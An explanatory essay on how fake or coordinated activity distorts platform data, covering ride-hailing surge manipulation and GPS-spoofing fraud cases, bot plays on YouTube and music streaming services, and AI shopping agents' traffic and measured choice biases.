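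Wright's objections are strong for a large city but weaker for an airport, where the drivers wait together. In May 2019 the local television station WJLA reported, in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, that drivers at the airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps for a minute or two several times a night. The station found 120 to 150 drivers in a car park, nearly all of whom complained about their pay. One said that they knew when planes would land and switched off five minutes before. He said the surge reached "$10, $12, sometimes $19", after which everyone switched back on. A month later Salon (2019) noted a second report, in which drivers from across the country told similar stories.

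In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues checked whether fares at Reagan airport fitted these accounts. Every few seconds, they recorded Uber's price for a trip from the airport to Washington's Union Station, then subtracted the normal cost of the journey to get the surge fee. They estimated demand from the number of seats on arriving planes. During commuting hours the surge fee rose for long periods, as it should when drivers are stuck in traffic. Between 8 pm and 2 am it repeatedly jumped and fell, with no apparent correlation to the arrivals.

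The missing correlation does not fit the driver's story perfectly. If drivers always switched off five minutes before a landing, surges should follow the landings. Schröder and colleagues allowed for a delay between the two, but even the best-fitting delays, of 5 and 38 minutes, showed no clear link. Perhaps planes landed so often in the evening that drivers could switch off at almost any moment. The seat count is also a crude measure, since it treats full and half-empty planes alike. The drivers' statements are therefore the main evidence of coordination, and the price data show that something other than passenger flow was moving the fares.

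### A game with two drivers

Wright's last objection was that the surge would vanish when the drivers returned. Schröder and colleagues assume that a driver who switches back on can accept a customer before the software lowers the fare. They use a two-driver game to show when this makes logging off worthwhile.

An average of D customers, between one and two, want a ride. If S drivers are online and S is less than D, the fare is

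base fare + maximum surge × (D − S) / D.

With enough drivers online, riders pay only the base fare. Suppose the base fare and the maximum surge are both $10, and D is 1.8. If both drivers stay online, the fare is $10 and each has a 90% chance of a customer, so each earns $9 on average. If one goes offline, the fare rises to $10 + $10 × 0.8/1.8, or $14.44. The driver who stayed online is certain of a customer and earns $14.44. The other returns to serve whoever is left, with an 80% chance of a customer, and earns $11.56 on average. If both go offline, the fare rises to $20 and each earns 90% of that on average, or $18.

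| Average demand | Both stay online | One goes offline: online driver | One goes offline: offline driver | Both go offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 customers | $9.00 each | $14.44 | $11.56 | $18.00 each |
| 1.2 customers | $6.00 each | $11.67 | $2.33 | $12.00 each |

When demand is 1.8, each driver earns more by going offline whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. Going offline earns a driver $11.56 instead of $9 if the other stays online, and $18 instead of $14.44 if the other goes offline too.

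When demand is 1.2, a driver who goes offline alone will probably miss out, and earns $2.33 instead of $6. But if the other driver is already offline, going offline too earns $12 instead of $11.67. Each driver's best choice now depends on what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Drivers who share a car park can build the necessary trust more easily, because they can talk and see who has switched off.

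Both examples assume that riders accept any fare. If higher fares deter some riders, drivers are more likely to find no customer, and staying online becomes the better choice in more cases. Schröder and colleagues simulated 160 drivers at one location, with riders who had different price limits and waited up to ten minutes for a cheaper fare. The simulation still produced long surges during rush hour and short, repeated ones in the evening, much like those at Reagan airport.

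### Similar prices in other cities

The incentive is not specific to Washington, so Schröder and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In June 2019 they collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 Uber routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. They separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from fast ones, which come from the surge fee, and measured how large and frequent the fast changes were.

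Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai resembled the one from Reagan airport, with strong, repeated surges, especially in the evening. San Francisco's surges were strong but infrequent, and Brussels and Johannesburg had almost none.

Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that these similarities do not prove that drivers caused all the surges. They had no data on which drivers were online, and only three to seven days of prices for each location. Trains arriving at a station in bursts, or pricing software that overreacts to a few requests, could also produce short, repeated surges. The simulation shows that coordinated log-offs can create such a pattern, but it does not rule out other causes. Reagan airport was the only place in the study where drivers' accounts confirmed the cause.

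If log-offs are common, they could distort more than the current fare. *Short term prediction of demand for ride hailing services* (2022) notes that surges encourage drivers to go where demand is high. An artificial surge would therefore draw more cars to an airport that already has a hundred waiting. Riders put off by the fare might never send a request, so the records would understate how many people wanted a car at the normal price.

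### False locations

Some drivers reported false positions instead of going offline. In August 2024, US prosecutors charged two New York-area men with selling modified phones and apps to more than 800 drivers over almost six years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers* describes one app, Fake GPS, that made drivers appear to be in areas with surging fares or let them join an airport queue before they arrived. Another, Screwber, showed drivers a rider's destination and approximate fare in advance, so they could accept only the most lucrative trips.

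A false position distorts the supply count in two places. The platform counts a free car in the busy district, where there is none, and leaves it out of the count where it really is, a few miles away. If enough drivers did this, the software would underestimate the shortage in the busy district and send riders cars that take far too long to arrive. The prosecutors did not allege this effect, but they said that passengers paid millions of dollars in fraudulent surge fees and that honest drivers lost surge fares and the best trips.

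According to the charges, drivers earned about $40 million with these phones and apps. That is roughly $50,000 per driver over the whole period. It was probably not all extra income, since many of those trips would have happened anyway. GDELT Cloud's *Developers of NYC 'Screwber' app sentenced to 2 years* (2026), an automated summary of a news story, reports that both men pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy.

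Other American cases involved false accounts. In 2023 a man from Kissimmee, Florida, pleaded guilty to a fraud that used driver accounts in stolen names, rider accounts that other people had set up in Mexico and elsewhere, several phones at once and a location-spoofing app. These tools closely resemble those of the Chinese trade. The U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted the case as wire fraud and identity theft. The fraud took in over $230,000, a small sum by comparison (*Florida man pleads guilty to defrauding rideshare company of over $230,000*, 2023).

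A larger group rented or sold accounts to people who could not get their own. The Record's *Brazilian gang defrauds Uber, Lyft, DoorDash using GPS spoofing and stolen IDs* reports that the group also sold spoofing tools that made rides appear longer, which raised the fare. These rides had real requests and passengers but false distances. A federal jury convicted one member, Thiago De Souza Prado, in 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revere, Massachusetts Man Sentenced in Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme* reports that he was sentenced to 70 months.

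### Surge caps, driver pay and location checks

After the reports from Reagan airport, Lyft threatened to deactivate drivers who tampered with surge pricing, and Uber capped the surge fee. The evening surges in Schröder and colleagues' data all peak at the same height because of this cap, so the pattern evidently continued after Uber imposed it.

The two-driver game helps explain why. If the cap falls from $10 to $5 and demand is 1.2, a driver whose colleague has gone offline earns $10.83 by staying online and $9 by going offline too, so the log-off collapses. But if demand is 1.8, a driver still earns more by going offline, whatever the other driver does. Staying online is always the better choice only if the cap falls below about $2.20, and a surge that low would do little to attract drivers during a real shortage.

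A cap can backfire when riders are sensitive to price. Without one, drivers logging off might push the fare so high that most riders give up, leaving nobody to pick up when the drivers return. The smaller surge under a cap keeps more riders, which makes going offline less risky for drivers. Schröder and colleagues instead recommend better public transport, which gives riders an alternative when fares jump, and shared rides, which reduce the number of cars needed. Both would take longer to arrange than a cap.

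Uber also changed how it paid drivers during a surge. It had traditionally multiplied the whole fare, and around this time it began to add a fixed amount instead. This made a surge worth the same on a short trip as on a long one, so drivers had less reason to hold out for long trips. It did not remove the reason to log off together, since the surge in the two-driver game is also a fixed amount. (A later section covers pricing algorithms that come with mathematical guarantees against false signals.)

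Newer versions of the app could detect tools that fake a phone's location, such as Fake GPS, so the sellers installed outdated versions on the phones they sold. They also advised one customer to use the tool only once a day, before going to the airport. Refusing connections from outdated versions would stop sellers from using them to avoid detection, but it would also lock out honest drivers whose phones are too old for the update.

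By 2026 a surge was only one of several reasons fares varied. In March and April, volunteers for the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports checked prices for the same Uber and Lyft rides at almost the same time. All 30 routes had more than one price, and the typical gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was about 50%. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people received 29 different prices. The companies say they do not use personal data to set base prices, but acknowledge using it for discounts and promotions.

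These differences would make the study by Schröder and colleagues harder to repeat, because one price every few seconds no longer represents what everyone on a route would pay. Log-offs could become more or less common. Consumer Reports found that the companies kept 43% to 49.5% of each fare, while drivers at Reagan airport had complained that they kept 35% to 40%. Drivers may now gain less from a higher fare, but they also have more cause for the grievance that led them to log off.

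### The cost of suspending honest drivers

Even an accurate fraud filter can suspend many honest drivers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drivers cheat, and the filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will suspend 90 cheats and 99 honest drivers.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for suspending drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reported that some drivers lost access when the software flagged them for taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, said in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part in these decisions. Uber had also deactivated some drivers because of low customer ratings.

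The authority did not say how many of the drivers suspected of fraud were innocent. It penalised Uber for the lack of human involvement and for informing drivers poorly, which would have broken the law even if every suspicion had been correct. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

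Fake bookings can make an honest driver look guilty. Liu, the driver in China, completed only 11 of his 31 bookings because other people had faked the rest. Software that looked for drivers who accept trips and do not complete them could easily have flagged him, but it would have missed a fraudulent driver who completed every phantom trip.

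## Automated plays on YouTube and music streaming services

YouTube told The New York Times that at one point in 2013 it had as much traffic from bots posing as people as from real visitors. According to the article, which the New Straits Times (2018) carried, some employees worried that the company's fraud detection system would start to classify fake traffic as real and real traffic as fake. Engineers called this prospect "the Inversion".

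### When most visitors are bots

The journalist Max Read explained in WNYC Studios' *When the Internet Is Mostly Fake* that fraud detectors distinguish real traffic from fake partly by how much of each there is, so a large enough change in the proportions can mislead them.

Suppose a detector measures only how long visitors watch a video, and 90% of bots but only 5% of people stop after exactly 30 seconds. The detector is designed on the assumption that most visitors are human, so it accepts whichever pattern is more common and flags the other.

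| People | Bots | Visits of exactly 30 seconds | Other visits | Pattern flagged | People flagged | Bots flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 230 | 970 | 30 seconds | 50 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 1,050 | 30 seconds | 50 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,130 | 1,070 | Any other length | 950 | 120 |

The detector catches 90% of the bots in both of the first two rows, so its results there can't be used to predict the failure that follows. Above 1,125 bots per 1,000 people, it rejects nearly all the people and accepts nearly all the bots, so about 96% of the traffic it accepts is bots. If it learned only from accepted traffic, it could keep rejecting people even after the number of bots fell back to 200 per 1,000 people.

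YouTube's system also used other evidence, and the press accounts say only that people feared this would happen. One protection is to have some examples that are known to be fake, no matter how common fake views become. YouTube's anti-fraud team often buys views to learn how the sellers operate, which also gives it views of known origin.

### Finding a spammer's accomplices

*In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2015), from Google and Cornell University, describes LEAS, a program that starts from known fakes to look for groups of accounts posting fake comments on YouTube. Many of these comments are just "cool" or "oh", so their text is little help in detecting fakes. LEAS instead links two accounts if they commented on the same videos around the same time, and gives the link more weight the more videos they have in common.

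The program starts with an account that YouTube's other security systems have caught, and collects the accounts around it. It leaves out accounts with more than 500 links, because known spammers rarely have that many. It then follows the links outward for a few steps, scores each account by how closely it is connected to the known spammer, and ranks the accounts. Finally, it cuts off the list at the point where the accounts above the cutoff have the smallest share of their links leading outside the group.

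For example, suppose ten accounts each have links to the other nine and to one outsider. Ten of their 100 links, or 10%, lead outside the group. Adding an ordinary commenter with one link to the group and 20 links elsewhere would raise the outside share to 29 in 121, or 24%, so the program stops at ten accounts.

In August 2015 the researchers ran LEAS on 30 days of comments, starting from 955 known spam accounts, and found roughly 24,000 more. About 8,500 of these turned up in searches from at least two known spammers. The researchers checked 36 of them by hand and judged all to be fake. The other 15,500 each turned up in only one search, and 98 of the 100 that the researchers checked were fake.

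The 98% figure may be too high for the rest of the 15,500 accounts, because the researchers chose those 100 only from tightly connected groups. Even with no errors among the 36 accounts, the error rate could be as high as about 8%, or nearly 700 of the 8,500. Li and colleagues did not estimate how many fake accounts LEAS missed.

LEAS does not assume that the majority is honest, so a surge of bots would not invert its results as it did those of the detector in the table. But it can find only accounts linked to ones that someone has already caught. It also can't detect bots that watch videos without logging in, because those views have no account to link.

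During the test runs, Google mostly deleted the fake activity and left the accounts open, which let them post again the next day. The number of accounts detected therefore stayed fairly steady through the week.

By 2018 YouTube's teams were trying to keep fake views below 1% of the total, which would still allow up to ten million in every billion. Michael H. Keller, a reporter for The New York Times, bought fake views and showed YouTube the videos. The company replied that the sellers had exploited two weaknesses it had already fixed. Later that day, Keller bought more views from six of the same sellers (FlowingData, 2018). The count rose again, though more slowly, and within a week all but two of the sellers had delivered.

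### Michael Smith's bots

Fake views on YouTube mostly help make a video look popular, but on music services each play also earns money directly. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using bots to play AI-generated songs on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. The prosecutors called it the first criminal case over artificially inflated music streaming, according to the press release reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Attorney announces indictment of Michael Smith* (2024).

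The indictment draws on an email that Smith apparently sent to himself. CMU (2024), a music business publication, reports his calculation. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each of which ran 20 bot accounts, and each bot played about 636 songs a day:

52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day.

Music Business Worldwide reports that the email, dated October 2017, put the royalties at $1,207,128 a year, which is half a cent per play. Each bot would have earned $3.18 a day, enough to cover even a $10 monthly subscription in a little over three days.

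Smith could not safely send all these plays to a few songs. One song with 661,440 plays a day would reach 241 million in a year, which would make an unknown artist look like a star. Spread over 10,000 songs, the same plays come to 66 per song per day, and over 200,000 songs, about three. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator. Neumeister (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Smith began working with the head of an AI music company and a music promoter in 2018. The calculation in the email is older than that partnership, so Smith seems to have had the bots first and looked for enough songs afterwards.

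A huge catalogue makes each song's plays look unremarkable, but it hides the bots less well. A bot that plays 636 songs a day, one after another without stopping, has only two minutes and 16 seconds for each. If two bots chose songs at random from the same 200,000, they would have more than 1,600 in common after a month, and two real people would hardly ever share that many obscure tracks. A method like LEAS could in principle find such accounts, although Smith made them harder to connect by routing them through different VPNs, which hide a user's location.

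In 2018 a music distribution company suggested that he might be committing fraud, and he replied that this was "absolutely wrong and crazy". The scheme continued until 2024. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million bot plays in a single month of 2023, a daily average about four times the rate in the email. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time.

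In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October, a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

Sources differ on how much Smith made. In a 2024 email, he boasted of more than four billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per play. Prosecutors alleged more than $10 million when they charged him, and reports of his sentence give just over $8 million. The last figure is the safest because it comes from the end of the case.

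### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Smith needed a partner to supply his songs, but anyone can now generate songs in bulk. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has run a detector for fully AI-generated music since January 2025. In April, Deezer (2025) reported that the share of such tracks among new uploads had almost doubled in three months. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) showed a further rise in September, and Deezer (2025) reported another in November. But in June 2025, Deezer (2025) stated that most AI-generated tracks were never played.

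The table also includes figures from Deezer (2026) and from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). A dash means that Deezer's announcement for that month doesn't give that figure.

| Month | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of all plays | Share of AI tracks' plays found fraudulent |
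|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | – | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | – | – |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | 85% (in 2025) |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |

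AI-generated tracks have added to other music, not replaced it. Without them, the totals stay between 77,000 and 97,000 tracks a day throughout the period, with no clear trend.

The 85% figure describes the worst month of 2025, since the January announcement says "up to 85%" and "depending on the month". The April announcement's summary omitted "up to", and its background notes still gave the old figure of 70%. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) repeated the 2025 figure and reported nearly 90,000 uploads a day. If 85% had held all year, real listening to AI-generated tracks would have been between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. It was probably somewhat higher, since most months were presumably below the peak.

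Most fraudulent plays on Deezer in 2025 went to music that its detector did not identify as AI-generated. Fraudulent plays made up 8% of all plays that year. Even if AI-generated tracks had 3% of all plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for only 2.6 of the 8 percentage points.

Deezer has sold its detection technology since January 2026, so it benefits if other companies see AI fraud as a serious problem. Its fraud figures also cover only the plays it caught.

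### Royalties from a shared pool

A fake play takes royalties from other musicians and inflates the play counts that recommendations and charts may use.

WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, points out that the royalties come from a limited pool, so any payment to a fraudster leaves less for everyone else. Suppose a service has $1 million to share out in a month and real users play tracks 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. If bots then add enough plays to make up 8% of the new total, the fraudsters collect $80,000 and each real play earns 0.46 cents.

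A bot's subscription adds a little to the royalty pool, but the bot takes out far more. At half a cent per play, one of Smith's bots would have drawn about $95 in a 30-day month. A person on the same plan who played 20 tracks a day would have directed only $3 to the musicians they played.

The service can undo this harm if it finds the false plays before it pays. Once it leaves them out of the calculation, every real play earns half a cent again.

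### Recommendations and charts

There is much less evidence on whether false plays bring real listeners to a song. Two experiments suggest that they can, though neither measured a live streaming service. In the artificial music market run by Salganik and Watts, false popularity became real for most songs. The simulated bots in *CoSimRec* had their largest effect on music.

Smith's case is poor evidence for this harm because he was seeking royalties and spread his plays across many songs, whereas someone who wanted a hit would concentrate them on a few. With 80.9 million plays in a month and 200,000 songs, the average song would have had about 400 plays, too few to get near a popular chart. The plays might still have affected recommendations for rarely played music, where a few co-plays count for more, but only if the bots also played songs that real people knew.

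Deezer has some evidence that AI-generated tracks reach real listeners on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. Because a single track is enough to be counted, the figure could be high even if such tracks were rare. If the typical newcomer brought 500 tracks, an AI share of about one in 600 would be enough to produce 57%. The figure also does not show how people found the tracks. A recommender misled by bots may have suggested them, but people could also have found them through a friend, a search or a video soundtrack.

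Deezer says AI-generated tracks get a low share of listening on its service because it does not recommend them. This is plausible, but Deezer began excluding them from recommendations soon after it began counting them, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The share may also be low because some of the tracks are not very good.

### Separate filters for payment and recommendation

Deezer now uses different filters for royalties and recommendations. It excludes plays from the royalty calculation when it detects manipulation of any kind, whether a person or a machine made the music. If its detector identifies a track as fully AI-generated, Deezer removes it from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, even if all the track's listeners are real.

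Between January 2025 and August 2026, Deezer excluded more than 42 million tracks in this way. That is about ten million more than the daily upload figures suggest, perhaps because improved versions of the detector also caught older tracks. In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would also take down AI-generated tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. It plans to add a switch by the end of the year that lets users hide AI-generated music from their search results.

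The detector identifies AI-generated tracks by artefacts that music generators leave in the audio, most of which people cannot hear. Deezer says it misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in every 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 of each arriving per day, it would miss about 180 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. These rates depend on which generators the fraudsters use, since a new one may leave different artefacts.

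Billboard, which publishes the main American music charts, uses the same detector to identify AI-generated songs in them. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 60% of streaming users wanted these songs kept out of the major charts. But detecting an AI-generated song does not show whether its plays are fake, so a chart that excluded every AI-generated song could still count plays by bots.

A human band that buys a million bot plays for its new single still passes the track filter's audio test, so the song remains eligible for recommendation. Deezer pays no royalties on the bot plays it detects, but it has not explained in its announcements whether it also removes them from the data its recommender learns from. Removing them would matter more than withholding royalties to a band that mainly wants an audience.

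## AI agents that shop and AI agents that set prices

An AI agent that visits an online shop is often acting for a real customer, unlike a streaming bot, which plays songs that no one hears. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide which pages to open and what to click, and it sometimes pays. Guo, Xu and Zhang note in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) that Meta's Muse can research products and buy them with the user's approval. A shop that deleted all automated activity from its records would therefore lose records of real sales along with misleading page views.

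### How much shop traffic comes from agents

Reports of AI traffic often count agents together with crawlers, which collect pages to train language models, and scrapers, which fetch current information for a chatbot's answer. The bot-detection firm HUMAN Security counts them separately in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). In December 2025, agents produced 1.7% of the AI traffic the firm observed, while crawlers produced 74% and scrapers 24%.

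DataDome, a competitor, attributes 1.25% of all requests on its customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026 to AI software, as Rijo reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026). That figure covers all industries and appears to include crawlers. If agents made up the same 1.7% of this AI traffic, they would account for about two in every 10,000 requests. This estimate is rough because the two firms have different customers and agent traffic is growing quickly. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) shows a 27% rise in August 2026 alone, with 46% of agent traffic going to e-commerce sites.

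Shares like this 46% are easy to misread as the share of shops' visitors that are agents. Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026) similarly reports that commerce received 48% of AI-bot activity in the second half of 2025, or about 100 billion hits, judging by the report's other figures. Bots of all kinds made more than 17 trillion hits on commerce sites over the whole year, so AI bots made only about 1% of those bot hits, if Akamai counted both the same way.

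AI agents place few orders, about one in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) cites data from the fraud-prevention firm Forter in which Muse accounts for 53% of agents' orders. Counting agents' orders leaves out the many more people who take a chatbot's advice and then place the order themselves.

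Growth rates are much more impressive. Lagonsin reports in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (2026) that traffic from shopping agents on the commercetools platform quadrupled in a month. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) shows that AI traffic to US retail sites was up 91% from a year earlier. But Adobe counts visits that arrive through links in AI tools, and most of those visitors are probably people.

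For now, agents distort page views more than sales. In August, HUMAN Security found that 80% of agent activity was on product and search pages and 2.1% was on checkout and payment pages. Some agents leave the payment to their user, so the checkout figure can miss purchases that began with an agent's search.

### Software that poses as an assistant

A program that visits a website normally sends a name, such as ChatGPT-User when ChatGPT fetches a page to answer someone. Any program can send the same name. In data from 2025, HUMAN Security found that 5.7% of the traffic using the name of an AI crawler or scraper was fake, as was about 16.7% of the traffic using ChatGPT-User. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counts 7.9 million fake ChatGPT-User requests, but the highest rate it gives for any name is 2.4%, for PerplexityBot. Forrester's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* (2026)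 reports a far higher share, from a brand-new website.

Part of the difference may come from how often real assistants visit each site. Ninety false visits make up 82% of the total if real assistants make 20 visits, but about 4% if they make 2,000. The detection firms also examine different customers and use different methods, so none of these rates applies to shops in general.

Some agents can prove who they are, such as ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests with a cryptographic key that HUMAN Security can verify. Most sites do not seem to check strictly whether a visitor is the agent it claims to be. According to PPC Land, DataDome visited 698,214 websites with software that falsely called itself a ChatGPT assistant, and 79.7% of them did not block or challenge it. A site could still let such a visitor in and exclude its activity from the site's sales statistics.

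The opposite mistake is to count an agent as a person. Perplexity's Comet, the largest source of agent traffic in HUMAN Security's August data, is a full web browser that a person can also use by hand. Amazon has sued Perplexity, and *PHANTOM* (Rösel, 2026) traces the dispute to the difficulty of identifying traffic from such hybrid systems.

False identities also corrupt a shop's data on where its customers come from. DataDome describes a surge of apparent visitors from ChatGPT that turned out to be scrapers, one of which opened 109 product pages in five seconds. Suppose 1,000 real visitors from ChatGPT place 30 orders, a rate of 3%. If the shop also counts 4,000 scrapers as visitors from ChatGPT, the recorded rate falls to 0.6%, and the shop may conclude that ChatGPT users rarely buy.

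### Prices that depend on browsing

Even legitimate use of shopping agents can distort the browsing data that a site uses to adjust prices. Suppose a hotel site receives 1,000 searches and 20 bookings a day. Then 25 of its usual visitors start using agents, and each agent makes 40 more searches a day than its owner would have. The site now records 2,000 searches a day but still only 20 bookings.

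If the pricing software treats searches as demand, it raises the price. If it uses bookings per search, which fall from 2% to 1%, it may lower the price instead. Neither price change reflects what travellers want. Airlines already monitor bookings per search, the look-to-book ratio, because automated searches can distort it.

An agent can also make a customer look less interested than they are. *Pricing Heuristics Against Non-human Transaction Orchestration Mechanisms* (Rösel, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at IE University in Madrid, examines sites that raise a price when the same visitor keeps coming back. Suppose a room costs $100 on the first visit and the price rises by $5 with each return visit. Someone who books on the fourth visit pays $115. An agent can make each visit in a new session that the site can't link to the others, and book on the fourth visit for $100. The site then records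 several new visitors who left and one who booked immediately, although they were all the same customer.

Rösel calls the lost $15 the cost of information and argues that it shrinks to zero as more agents compare prices independently. This also happens if the site varies its prices at random. If prices are spread evenly between $100 and $120, the price from one look averages $110, the lowest of four independent looks averages $104, and the lowest of 19 averages $101.

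This argument applies only if the site treats every session separately. A site that shows prices only to logged-in customers could still connect the visits, and some agents work inside their users' accounts. A site that charges everyone the same price has no premium to lose. Customers also benefit when an agent avoids the premium, so the shop's loss is not necessarily a loss to the market.

### Rösel's 29 sessions

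To find out whether agents behave differently from people, Rösel built a test site that could act as a hotel or airline shop. People and agents received tasks, and the site recorded 13 human and 16 agent sessions. Rösel sorted the actions into cart, dwell, navigation and filter actions, then estimated how likely people and agents were to move from one kind of action to another.

A new session's score depends on which of these two patterns it resembles more. Suppose that after opening a hotel page, people stay to read it 60% of the time and agents stay 20% of the time, and both return to the filters the rest of the time. A visitor who reads three pages out of ten and returns to the filters after the other seven is closer to the agents. The method measures the distance to each pattern using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.18 for people and 0.03 for agents here. It then converts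 the difference between these distances into a probability that the visitor is an agent. That probability also depends on a sensitivity setting, and two reasonable settings give 54% and 83% in this example.

Rösel used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every human session with every agent session and counts the pairs whose scores are in the wrong order. Rösel reports two such pairs and a probability of 0.0006 that chance would separate the groups so well. These figures don't fit 13 and 16 sessions, which form 208 pairs. Two wrong pairs out of 208 would give a probability of about one in eight million. A probability of 0.0006 matches a comparison of eight sessions with eight, so the test may have used only about half the sessions.

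Even if the score classified all 29 sessions correctly, that would prove little about a live shop. The true error rate could still be as high as 21% for people and 17% for agents. If one visit in 100 came from an agent, wrongly flagging just 5% of people would produce about five false alarms for every agent found. The separation would also look better than it is if Rösel tested the score on the same sessions that supplied the two patterns. An agent's behaviour can also change with the next software update.

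The pricing defence can work without knowing for certain whether each visitor is an agent. Rösel mixed the human sessions with simulated agent sessions at six contamination rates and used reinforcement learning to train pricing software on the mixtures. The software is trained to minimise its regret under the worst demand pattern within a set distance of the training data. Training also penalises it for giving away the premium, especially when the visitor is probably an agent, and a separate measure limits the harm to ordinary customers. Rösel ran these experiments on 384 specialised chips, but the simulated agents were based on patterns in those few sessions, so the added computing power could not supply behaviour that the original agents never showed.

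### What shopping agents choose

Purchases by AI agents raise a different problem, because an agent may have preferences of its own. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested for such preferences in a mock shop with eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The researchers asked a model to choose a product suitable for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

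The models made different choices from the same products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. As expected, all three models favoured lower prices and higher ratings, but they also favoured products with an "Overall Pick" label and avoided sponsored ones.

A product's position strongly affected how often the models chose it. The table shows how often each model would choose each place if all eight products were identical, calculated from the estimates by Allouah and colleagues. Without position bias, each place in the top row would get 12.5% of the choices and the whole bottom row would get 50%.

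| Model | Top row, first | Top row, second | Top row, third | Top row, fourth | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

Telling the models to ignore position did not reduce the bias much. Replacing the page with a plain list of product data did not remove it either, so the layout was not the main cause.

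In other tests, one product was clearly best because it was slightly cheaper or better rated than seven otherwise identical ones. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o missed it 71.7% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Larger differences reduced the errors.

### How a shared bias looks like consumer taste

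People have biases too, but their biases differ, so many cancel out in a shop's total sales. That doesn't happen with thousands of agents running the same model, because they all share the same biases.

Suppose 1,000 people a week buy a stapler, and their tastes are spread evenly over eight products, so each sells 125. Then 200 of them leave the choice to agents that pick product A 45% of the time. Product A now sells 100 to the people who choose for themselves and 90 through agents, 190 in total. A ranking system that learns from sales would treat this 52% increase as a change in taste and move product A up the page. More people would then see it and buy it, and so would any agents that favour the top row.

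If a model update then cuts the agents' preference for A from 45% to 25%, A's sales fall to 150. The shop sees a 21% drop even though no customer has changed their mind. Allouah and colleagues observed a shift of this kind when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version. The products' shares changed substantially, and the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

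A shop could correct for position, as in the eleven-click example, but it would need a separate correction for each version of each model. A correction based on human shoppers, such as Greminger's estimates for Expedia, would be wrong for agents.

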